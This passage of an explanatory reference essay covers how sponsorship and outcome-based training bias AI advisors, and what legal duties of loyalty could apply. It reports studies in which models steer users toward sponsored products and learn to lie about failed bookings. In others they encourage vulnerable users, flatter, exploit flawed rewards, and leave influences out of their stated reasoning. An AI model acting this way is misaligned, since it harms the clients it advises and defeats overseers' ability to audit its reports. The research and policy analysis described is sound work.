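| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

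The request for a table worked best, and Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to make it would be far cheaper than retraining every chatbot. But the table may not be the main reason the request worked, because the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked nearly as well alone. That instruction suits flights because the client knows in advance what she wants. Someone choosing between two treatments or two annuities often needs the advisor to tell her what to compare, so she could not write such an instruction herself.

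Telling the model to disregard sponsors does not have this drawback. But a client will only think to do this if she suspects there is a sponsor, and the models often did not mention that there was one.

The payday-loan result also held up. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that a client in distress cannot compare offers and that only safer training can protect her. They are guessing, because they tested the added requests only on flights. A table of ways to borrow, with the yearly cost of each, might deter her from taking a payday loan.

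Their count may also be somewhat too high, because it included any reply that named one of the lenders or used a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low.

### Newer models and slanted questions

It is unclear whether newer models are less likely to recommend sponsored options. Two of the downloadable models, both from the Chinese Qwen family, came out in February and April 2026. They recommended the sponsored flight in 81% and 73% of trials, the highest rates of the twelve.

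*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested a more recent OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol. A good shopping assistant asks the client what she wants before it recommends anything, so Li looked at whether a sponsor could influence the question. In one example, the sponsor makes headphones B, which are more comfortable than headphones A but worse on another quality (say, sound). Both have the same battery life. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A client who cares mostly about sound, then comfort, truthfully answers "comfort". A second model, which has no information about the sponsor, reads her answer and recommends B, although A would suit her much better.

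Li ran 40 invented cases like this one. When Li told gpt-6-sol only that the platform would benefit from one product and that the model should stay helpful, its questions covered both of the qualities that mattered in 39 cases, and no recommendation changed. When Li told it to ask about the sponsor's strong point and leave out the rival's, the sponsor's share of recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. Twelve of the 40 simulated clients ended up worse off and none better off.

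The first result is mildly encouraging, but it does not show that gpt-6-sol would do better at booking flights, because the prompt did not include an instruction to favour the sponsor, as the one in the flight tests did. The second result matters for any rule that judges advice by whether it fits what the client said. Another language model reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the client's answer. It identified the problem only when it had to assess whether the question had covered the important trade-off. A court or regulator could treat a slanted question as a breach of the duty of care, but it would have to examine the questions as well as the advice.

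Researchers usually run such tests through an API, the interface that lets programs send text to a model, but consumers use an app or website. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) argues that auditors should test the versions consumers use, because how a company designs its chatbot can affect which product the chatbot recommends.

### Do people follow sponsored advice?

A biased recommendation does little damage if people ignore it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers designated a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, at random, and divided the participants into five groups:

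- **Search.** A search page put sponsored books at the top of the results.
- **Neutral chatbot.** A chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuading chatbot.** The chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Persuading chatbot with disclosure.** Participants also learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
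- **Secretly persuading chatbot.** The chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each participant who used a chatbot got one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed no bias.

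| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with disclosure | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Secretly persuading chatbot | 40.7% | 9.5% |

In the experiment, people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Letting the model argue for sponsored books had a large effect on people's choices, while putting them first, on a search page or in a chat, had little. None of the five models was significantly more persuasive than the others. These results support OpenAI's decision to promise independent answers, since they suggest that an ad has much less effect when it stays out of the answer. They also show how much a company could gain by breaking such a promise.

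Salvi and colleagues compared the chatbot with a search page, so the experiment does not show whether a chatbot persuades people better than a human bookseller would.

The chatbots rarely made false claims. They praised sponsored books, tailored the praise to the reader, and wrote on average 67 more words about them than about the others. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, which predicted their choices better than enthusiasm for the sponsored book did. A rule against false claims would prohibit almost none of this, because a comparison can be slanted even when every sentence in it is true.

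### Why the label did so little

The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still have some effect, because with groups of this size the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The two groups also took part in separate rounds of the research, a few weeks apart. Even with a fall of 12 points, almost half of the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book, so disclosure fell well short of protecting them, as it did in the coin-jar experiments.

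Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the advertising. The detection scores fit this explanation, averaging only 35.1% even with a label on every sponsored book. The models' arguments were also almost the same with or without labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Some patients in clinical trials similarly see a researcher's investment in the drug as a sign that it is good.

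Without labels, most people in the persuasion groups noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuading chatbot reported any, but they were usually right about which books it had promoted.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They propose separating the part of a system that recommends products from the company's commercial aims, having outsiders audit system prompts, or restricting the persuasive techniques shopping assistants may use.

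### Did the buyers lose anything?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuading chatbot. It fell by 1 point in the search group, which was not a significant change. A fall from 35% to 30%, for example, would mean that about one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds.

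Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That conclusion seems too strong. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group preferred a dollar. Persuaded participants may have kept their books as often as the others because few people in any group cared much which book they got.

The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer people, but it was not designed to test whether steering hurts them. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest, and someone who ends up with one good novel instead of another has lost very little. Participants were also not spending their own money. A real sponsor might pay for promotion precisely because its product is overpriced, like the flights in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Those tests show that models will recommend a worse deal, and the book experiment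 shows that people often take a chatbot's recommendation. Neither study tested both steps together, and people may well resist more when following the advice would cost them an extra $700.

### When the model reads the ad

A chatbot's advice can change even if nobody instructs it to favour a sponsor. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. Shryock (2026) describes the study in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*. Omar's team gave 33 clinical cases written by doctors to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes with a real drug advertisement just before the case. The ad was clearly labelled and did not ask the model to recommend anything. The patient and the possible treatments were the same with or without the ad.

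Across 258,559 answers, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four instances the ad took a model from never choosing the drug to always choosing it, including two models' choice of dapagliflozin for heart failure (Jeannot, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*). The ad raised the selection rate by more than 20 percentage points for Google's three models and by 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, but had no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced models.

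The ads mostly shifted choices among medically appropriate treatments. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The researchers did not study whether the changed advice affected prescriptions, costs or patients' health. A patient might lose nothing from such a switch, or might pay much more for a branded drug that works no better than a generic.

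An ad might justify changing a recommendation if it supplied a fact about the drug that the model lacked. But an advertiser picks the facts that favour its product, and the models had no matching ads for the alternatives. Jeannot reports that when models explained their choices in their own words, those that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% for those that chose something else. Only 29.9% of the explanations mentioned the ad.

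OpenAI's stated limits would have kept ads like these away from health questions in ChatGPT. On other topics, its promise of independent answers depends partly on whether the model can read the ad. If the system adds the ad after the model finishes its answer, and keeps it out of the text the model reads before its next answer, the ad cannot influence the advice in this way. The client cannot tell from a "Sponsored" label whether the model can read the ad.

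Omar and colleagues recommend keeping promotional material separate from clinical advice and disclosing when an AI system has received advertising. They also suggest asking a model the same question with and without the ad to see whether the recommendation changes. A patient who doesn't see the model's input can't run this test, but a developer, hospital or regulator with access to the system can.

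## Language models trained on what users do and how things turn out

The chatbots that promoted sponsored flights were following an instruction in the prompt. A training reward can bend advice without one.

### From advice to reward

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on outcomes to help people choose a television. The process could run like this:

1. A client asks for advice and the model answers.
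2. The client acts on the answer, for example by buying a television.
3. The company records a measured outcome, such as a thumbs-up, a purchase or a return visit the next day.
4. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict that record from the text of a conversation. It needs one because training produces many answers that no client has ever seen.
5. Training makes answers with high predicted scores more likely, and the company offers the retrained model to clients.

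At every step after the first, the score can rise without benefiting the client. She may buy only because the answer misled her, or give a thumbs-up before the television arrives. If cheerful answers tend to get a thumbs-up, the reward model may give high scores to cheerful answers that are wrong. Because training raises the average score, it can favour an answer that pleases most clients even if it ruins a few.

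*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta used this process to train a model that rewrites advertisers' text on Facebook. Advertisers had often run the same ad with different wordings, so the researchers paired these versions and marked the one with more clicks per view as better. They trained a reward model on the pairs, then used it to train the writing model. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those with a model trained only to imitate good examples. Most advertisers want sales, but sales were too rare to give a clear signal, so the researchers used clicks instead.

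Meta also tried the process on its Meta AI chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, rewarded answers that users were likely to mark with a heart. Users mark about one answer in a thousand this way. Hearts seemed a good measure partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. The researchers also rewarded helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), and tried three weights for hearts.

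| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get a heart, so the model began to say goodbye to people who had not finished. That habit is easy to spot. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, which is more worrying for an advisor.

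### Training that bent the advice

An early experiment suggested that training a model on user feedback can teach it to deceive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea.

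In another setting, users described a temptation such as drugs or theft. Most gave good feedback only to sound advice, but a few approved of encouragement to give in. Even when these few were 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. It could tell them apart because the conversation included details of each user's background.

The safeguards only partly worked. The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to stop the harmful encouragement, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. They also had another model remove harmful conversations. That stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

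The experiment cannot measure how common such users are, because the researchers invented them. But a chatbot with millions of users would surely have some.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over a more ordinary audience. They told two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and to stay truthful. Twenty simulated people with different personalities compared two versions of each text, and training reinforced the version most of them preferred. The table covers models that also learned to predict the audience's reasons. Its second column shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version. A language model judged which texts contained false or misleading claims.

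| | Comparisons won | Misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, though often not by much. Llama's sales pitches won clearly more often, and only about three more in every thousand were misleading. The study's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training runs, and the 14% is a rise from 2.3% to 2.6%. The strongest result is for Qwen's social media posts, where misleading claims nearly tripled. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so training for engagement does not always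 increase deception.

The audience in that study was simulated, although real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far 56,283 chatbot conversations moved the political opinions of real British adults, and trained a reward model to predict the change. At each turn, they used it to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 options. This moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale for two Llama models, but by only about 0.6 points for models from OpenAI and xAI, which had already been through their developers' own training.

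The models trained on opinion change also made more factual claims per conversation. Across the experiments, which covered 76,977 people, methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. All of these models were instructed to persuade, so the reward was not the only influence on their behavior. But a developer who rewards an advisor whenever clients follow its advice also rewards persuasion.

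### The mix of users in training

Two studies from late 2026 look at how the choice of users and measures affects what a model learns. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to be empathetic by rewarding it according to the emotional reactions of simulated users. In the published set of user profiles they used, 24.6% of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They varied that share from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who was at fault in a dispute.

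Before training, the model told 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. This share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the percentage of training users who sought validation, and did not rise when none did. The model became more lenient with everyone, but it remained about as good at distinguishing people who were at fault from people who were not.

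Williams and colleagues' model, by contrast, singled out a few users. The results probably differ because users' backgrounds in that study showed who would welcome bad advice, while Zhang and colleagues hid what each user wanted. When Zhang and colleagues revealed the user's goal during training, the model mostly flattered those who wanted flattery. A developer who hides users' traits from the model may therefore spread the harm to everyone instead of preventing it.

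Asking the model for honesty hardly helped. False reassurance rose by 11 percentage points for people at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't. But in the flight tests, asking a chatbot to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors almost eliminated the bias. A habit learned in training therefore seems harder for a client to override with a request than an instruction is, though this comparison is only suggestive because it rests on small models doing very different tasks.

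The other study, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026), comes mostly from staff of Slingshot AI, which offers a mental-health chatbot called Ash. The researchers trained a model to predict what users would do next, such as agree, complain, report an insight, write a longer message or come back within days. They could then use any mixture of these predictions as a reward, and tried ten mixtures on simulated users.

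When the researchers rewarded the model only for getting users to agree, users agreed more often and expressed less distress. But they also wrote shorter messages, so the researchers concluded that people were confiding less rather than feeling better. When the model was rewarded only for getting long messages, users dwelt on their problems and expressed more distress. Rewarding a mixture of 26 predictions avoided both problems.

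Agreement alone achieved 95% of the mixture's improvement in the predicted rate at which users returned. A developer who looked only at whether users returned could barely have told the flattering advisor from the better one.

Slingshot AI then tried the mixed reward on real users, with about 6,700 people in each group. Over three weeks, the reward raised the share who returned the next day by 2.2 percentage points and the share who returned after a week by 2.6 points. Users also reported more insights and expressed more positive feelings.

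These are better signs than return visits alone, but the reward also included them, so they are not an independent check. The researchers did not measure whether depression improved, because too few users complete the questionnaires. They point out that people who use Ash more tend to improve more, but people who feel helped may also be more likely to keep using it.

### Evidence on the other side

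Rewarding a model for favouring the company does not always make it lie more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service models. The model first answers a neutral question that shows whether it knows what a customer is owed, such as a refund. It then deals with the customer under a prompt that makes refusing the refund good for the company. Training small models on rewards that favoured the company did not significantly increase their lying, though the training runs were small and could easily have missed a moderate increase. Training them towards honesty significantly reduced lying. In another run, the researchers trained a model on how well its deception worked. It lied no more often under pressure, but its lies in ordinary conversations succeeded more often.

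The clearest positive result comes from changing when people rate the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the products' features. In one example, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, but none in the shop had it. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation falsely claimed that two of the televisions had 8K. It correctly said that none did when it was trained instead on ratings given after the shopper had learned how the purchase turned out.

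The training formula from the start of this reference shows why. Suppose the shopper rates a false answer 5 and an honest one 3 at the end of the chat. The average is 4, so training pushes the false answer up by 1 and the honest one down by 1. If the shopper instead rates the chatbot after unpacking the television, the false answer gets 1 and the honest one still gets 3. The average is now 2, so training pushes the false answer down by 1 and the honest one up by 1.

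Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could hurt people, so Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate the shoppers and what happened to them. Because the simulated outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had said, the chatbot could not raise its score by making a television sound better than it was.

They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 real people. Benefit in the table is 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that lacked what they needed. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

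| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same at the end of the chat, so a satisfaction survey at that point would not have revealed that one of them was misleading users.

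### Why some rewards worked better

Liang and colleagues' method works when the client can eventually see what was wrong with the advice. A shopper can check a television's resolution, and Williams and colleagues' traveller would find out at the airport that there was no booking. The method would help less with someone who wants to hear that a quarrel was not his fault, since he may be just as pleased with that answer a year later. Such cases need a different measure. It could be the judgement of someone who knows what happened, or a mixture like Ash's, in which a gain on one signal does not hide a loss on another.

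Delayed ratings also provide little information about the options the client did not choose. In the trial with real people, participants who didn't buy a product learned nothing more about the products, so they had no way to find out if a chatbot had wrongly told them that none would suit them. A chatbot that talks people out of booking trips could go unnoticed for the same reason.

Simulated outcomes carry a further risk when advice has slow or uncertain results. A simulation can easily show a client her pension in 30 years, but it may be wrong about how the investments will do. Liang and colleagues stress that the advisor cannot influence this error, but the advisor can still pick it up in training. If the simulation is too optimistic about shares, training will favour advice to buy them.

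An advisor rewarded for good outcomes could also protect its score by giving vague answers to people with hard problems, just as a surgeon paid by results may turn away frail patients. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

### Asking the model why

A client might ask the chatbot what influenced its advice. Williams and colleagues prompted the model they had trained on the users with temptations to write out its reasoning before it answered. When the model encouraged a vulnerable user, its reasoning nearly always contained a justification that this was good for the user, even if that required misreading the situation. Sometimes the reasoning included an explicit statement that misleading the user would be for the best, which the model left out of its reply. The researchers had not trained the model on written reasoning, so these excuses were a side effect of rewarding its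 answers.

They compare this to motivated reasoning in people. It also resembles the behavior of the Canadian advisors who sincerely believed in expensive funds, although nobody knows whether the model's written reasons reflect what produced its answers.

Research on more capable models gives little reason to trust such reports. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a flawed reward. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The models in the drug-advertisement study also rarely mentioned the ads they had read.

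These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may report more. But a developer would have to test that, because rewarding a model for pleasing users would also produce explanations that sound sincere.

### Finding what a model has learned

Testers can look for a learned bias without asking the model about it. Zhang and colleagues compared each trained model with its untrained version on cases where the team knew who was at fault, and counted how often each gave false reassurance. They ran the same test on chatbots released by other groups. Five of the six usable ones gave more false reassurance than their original versions to people who asked for honesty. Standard tests of flattery and empathy did not detect the change in the team's own models.

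This method requires the untrained version, which companies rarely release for their commercial chatbots. It also works only if testers guess what to look for. If a model misbehaves with just 2% of users, a tester who does not know what distinguishes those users may never trigger the misbehavior. Williams and colleagues therefore think the best place to look is the conversations used in training, which only the developer has.

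In an experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to give answers that a flawed reward model would score highly, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model messages, which is usually all a client or an outside regulator can do.

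### What a client could be told

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes that a chatbot disclose a conflict whenever a reasonable person would consider it compromised by its owner's financial interests, ownership or politics. The notice could appear at the top of the message. For instance, if payday lenders had funded the company, the chatbot would have to disclose that when someone asked about business loans.

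That would work for a fact the company knows. With an outcome-trained advisor, the company knows what it rewarded but may not know what the model learned. Han and colleagues struggled to work out what the reward for hearts had changed, because users had defined the target and the researchers had to infer it from the model's answers. They saw a more cheerful tone, but said their methods were too crude to find subtler changes.

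A developer could still tell clients a good deal:

- what it measured, and how much weight each measure had
- whether people gave their ratings before or after they knew the outcome
- who the users in training were, which Zhang and colleagues think developers should report as routinely as the reward itself
- how the model's advice changed in tests

When one company trains the model and another offers it, the company that trained it may be the only one that knows these things. Lange argues that fiduciary duties should fall on whoever has control, so whoever sets the training objective owes the user loyalty in choosing it.

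Suppose Meta had told users, "We rewarded this assistant for answers that people mark with a heart, which made it more cheerful and less helpful." This notice would be honest, and a reasonable client would probably want it, but she could do very little with it because it applies equally to every answer. A broker's client who hears about a $50 commission on fund B at least knows which recommendation to doubt. Yet clients in the coin-jar experiments did badly even when they knew exactly which way the advice was biased.

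Consent is an even harder problem. Ash's users opted in to research on their data with names removed, and the terms of service covered which version of the chatbot they got. Agreeing to that use of their data is different from agreeing to take advice from a model trained partly to get them to return. A person in distress may also have no other advisor to turn to.

The most detailed public accounts of these rewards are in research papers. Han and colleagues published the weights they tried, and Zhu and colleagues listed the behaviours they predicted, but few clients will read either paper. OpenAI and some other developers publish long documents about how they want their models to behave, which may differ from what the training measured.

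Users sometimes learn about a training reward only after it has caused a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered people too much. The company then explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. OpenAI could have announced the new reward in advance, but it could not have warned people about the effect because its tests before the launch had not measured flattery.

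## Proposals to put a duty of loyalty on AI companies

If clients can do little with a notice about how a company rewarded its model, the law could instead require the company to act in the clients' interests. Regulators and scholars have proposed several versions of this duty of loyalty for companies that build or run AI advisors. Courts are unlikely to impose one without new legislation, because a fiduciary duty usually depends on what the advisor has undertaken to do.

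### Who counts as a fiduciary

Most British car buyers use credit. The dealer agrees a price with the customer and then arranges a loan from a finance company, which pays the dealer a commission. The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) concerned three such sales. The dealers had either not mentioned the commission or disclosed only that the lender might pay one. The customers argued that the dealers were their fiduciaries, which would make the commissions bribes or secret profits. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

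The UK Supreme Court held that a person becomes a fiduciary by taking on responsibility for someone else's property or affairs when he knows, or ought to realise, that she will expect him to be loyal. He can promise this expressly, or a court can infer the promise from his conduct. Neither a customer's trust in him nor her dependence on him is enough, because the court treats both as consequences of a fiduciary relationship, not causes of it.

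The dealers had never offered to put their own interests aside. They were plainly trying to sell cars at a profit, and arranging the loan was part of the sale rather than a separate service. They also had no authority to sign anything on the customer's behalf. The court held that offering to find someone the best deal is not the same as offering to act selflessly.

One customer, Mr Johnson, still won under a consumer-credit law that lets courts reopen unfair lending relationships. His lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to 25% of the amount he borrowed and 55% of the interest and fees he paid. The dealer's documents described a choice from a "select panel of lenders", but this lender had the right to take or refuse each loan before any other lender saw it. Johnson had not read the documents, but the court doubted that a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to do so. It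 ordered the lender to pay him the commission with interest.

Johnson's claim depended on the details of his case, and the court said that hiding a commission does not always make a relationship unfair. A customer would be in a much stronger position if the dealer were her fiduciary. The dealer could then keep the commission only with full disclosure and her informed consent. Without these, the lender would owe her the amount of the commission even if she had lost nothing.

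A shopping assistant on a retailer's website looks much like the car dealer, since customers know the shop wants to sell. A paid service that offers only medical or financial advice is a stronger candidate for a fiduciary duty, because advice is all the client is buying. A general-purpose chatbot falls in between. Its users know the company wants their business, but they may not know it could gain from a particular answer.

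### Why the duty cannot fall on the software

*Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that an AI system cannot itself owe a duty of loyalty. The law treats software as a tool of the person using it, and a tool has no money to pay damages. The duty would therefore have to fall on the developer, the deployer or both.

Agency law imposes a duty of loyalty on people who act on someone else's behalf. An estate agent selling a client's house, for example, must not secretly favour a buyer who pays him. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to extend this duty to AI companies, because agency requires the client to control what the agent does, and a chatbot user does not control OpenAI. They conclude that legislation or regulation would have to create the duty.

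Kolt also uses agency law to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agent may have information the client lacks, use its discretion badly or act in someone else's interest. Kolt doubts that monitoring and punishment will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can explain. He proposes making their activity more visible and settling who is liable for the harm they cause.

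### Schwab's cash holdings

A firm that already owes its clients a fiduciary duty still owes it when it automates its advice. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes a case against three investment-advice subsidiaries of Charles Schwab, a large US broker. Their robo-advisor divided each client's savings between investments and cash, and Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

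Suppose a client invested $100,000 and the robo-advisor held $10,000 of it in cash. If Schwab's bank paid her 0.2% on the cash and lent it out at 3.2%, it would earn $300 a year, the same as a 0.3% annual fee on her whole account. If her other investments earned 7%, holding the cash would cost her $680 a year in lost returns, more than twice what Schwab would gain.

Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. According to the SEC, Schwab had based it on how much money it wanted to make. Its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns without reducing their risk. The Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, most of it as a penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. Less than a week earlier, a federal judge had dismissed a lawsuit in which clients claimed that Schwab had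 breached its fiduciary duty through the same product (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

The SEC's charges concerned what Schwab had told its clients. The settlement required an independent consultant to review the firm's disclosures and marketing, but did not limit the cash in clients' portfolios. Disclosure law can therefore punish a firm for giving a false reason for its advice, while letting it keep much of its stake in that advice if it describes the stake accurately.

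This case was also easier to prove than a case about a trained model might be, because people at Schwab had chosen the cash levels and the firm had studied the effect of those levels.

### The SEC's proposal on predictive technology

A year later, the SEC proposed to go beyond disclosure. Its *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) cited Schwab as an example of what could go wrong. The proposed rules covered any technology that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes", including language models and even a spreadsheet that used past market returns to suggest how to divide a client's savings. They did not cover a web page that only showed the client's account balance.

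A broker or investment advisor using such technology with clients would have had to take three steps:

1. Test it for conflicts of interest before using it and periodically afterwards. A conflict existed whenever the technology took into account an interest of the firm or of someone who worked for it.
2. Decide whether the conflict put that interest ahead of the client's.
3. If it did, promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

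Under this test, a firm had a conflict if its algorithm considered how profitable each fund was to the firm, even as one of fifty factors. The firm could leave the conflict in place only if the second step showed that clients' interests still came first. Conflicts that arose only because the firm wanted to open a new account were exempt.

The SEC's proposal applied regardless of the firm's intentions. In one of the SEC's examples, an algorithm unintentionally favours the firm's own investments because it has up-to-date costs for them but old, higher costs for identical ones from rivals. The proposal also covered features that encourage clients to trade but recommend nothing, such as phone notifications, whereas Regulation Best Interest applies only to recommendations.

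The SEC gave two main reasons for not relying on disclosure. These systems interact with clients constantly and adapt to each one, so an accurate disclosure could be long, technical and soon out of date. They can also spread a conflict of interest to many clients very quickly.

The SEC also pointed out that firms can measure the effect of a conflict by comparing two versions of a system. Suppose an algorithm recommends the firm's own funds to 40% of clients when it has data on the firm's profits, and to 25% when it does not. The conflict then accounts for 15 percentage points. The firm could eliminate the conflict by removing the profit data. If it kept the data and adjusted the algorithm until the share fell back to 25%, the algorithm might still recommend the firm's funds to the wrong clients.

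An investment advisor trained on outcomes would have fitted the SEC's definition closely, because its training optimises for clients' behaviour or results. Testing it would be more expensive, because the developer would have to train a second model without the suspect part of the reward.

### Objections and withdrawal

On the day of the proposal, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda objected that other rules had recently dealt with brokers' and investment advisors' conflicts of interest (Uyeda 2023). The trading app Robinhood had made a related argument two years earlier, when the SEC asked for comments on apps that encourage trading. It said that investors can deal with conflicts of interest if firms disclose them adequately. The coin-jar experiments are evidence against that, at least for ordinary clients.

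*SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI*, by the law firm Dechert, described a significant expansion of financial firms' duties and a move away from the traditional reliance on disclosure. Another law firm's commentary, published on Mondaq, warned that the definitions could cover almost every communication with a client. This criticism seems fair, because the rule reached spreadsheets. A rule limited to systems that learn from clients' behaviour or from the firm's revenue would have avoided much of this problem and still covered outcome-trained advisors.

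The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the SEC does not intend to issue final rules on any of them and would have to make a new proposal if it later decided to do so. Investment advisors who use AI therefore remain subject to their ordinary fiduciary duty.

### Information fiduciaries

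The SEC's proposal applied only to investment firms. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, had suggested a much broader duty in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because they hold sensitive information about people who depend on them and cannot check how the companies use it. He concluded that the law could forbid the companies to use that information against those people.

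In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen replied that the comparison fails when a company's main business conflicts with its users' interests. A social network that sells advertising earns more when people spend more time on it, whether or not they benefit. Its directors also owe duties to shareholders, who want it to earn more. Khan and Pozen worried that a weak duty of loyalty would make such companies look trustworthy and distract from stronger measures, such as breaking them up or restricting their business models.

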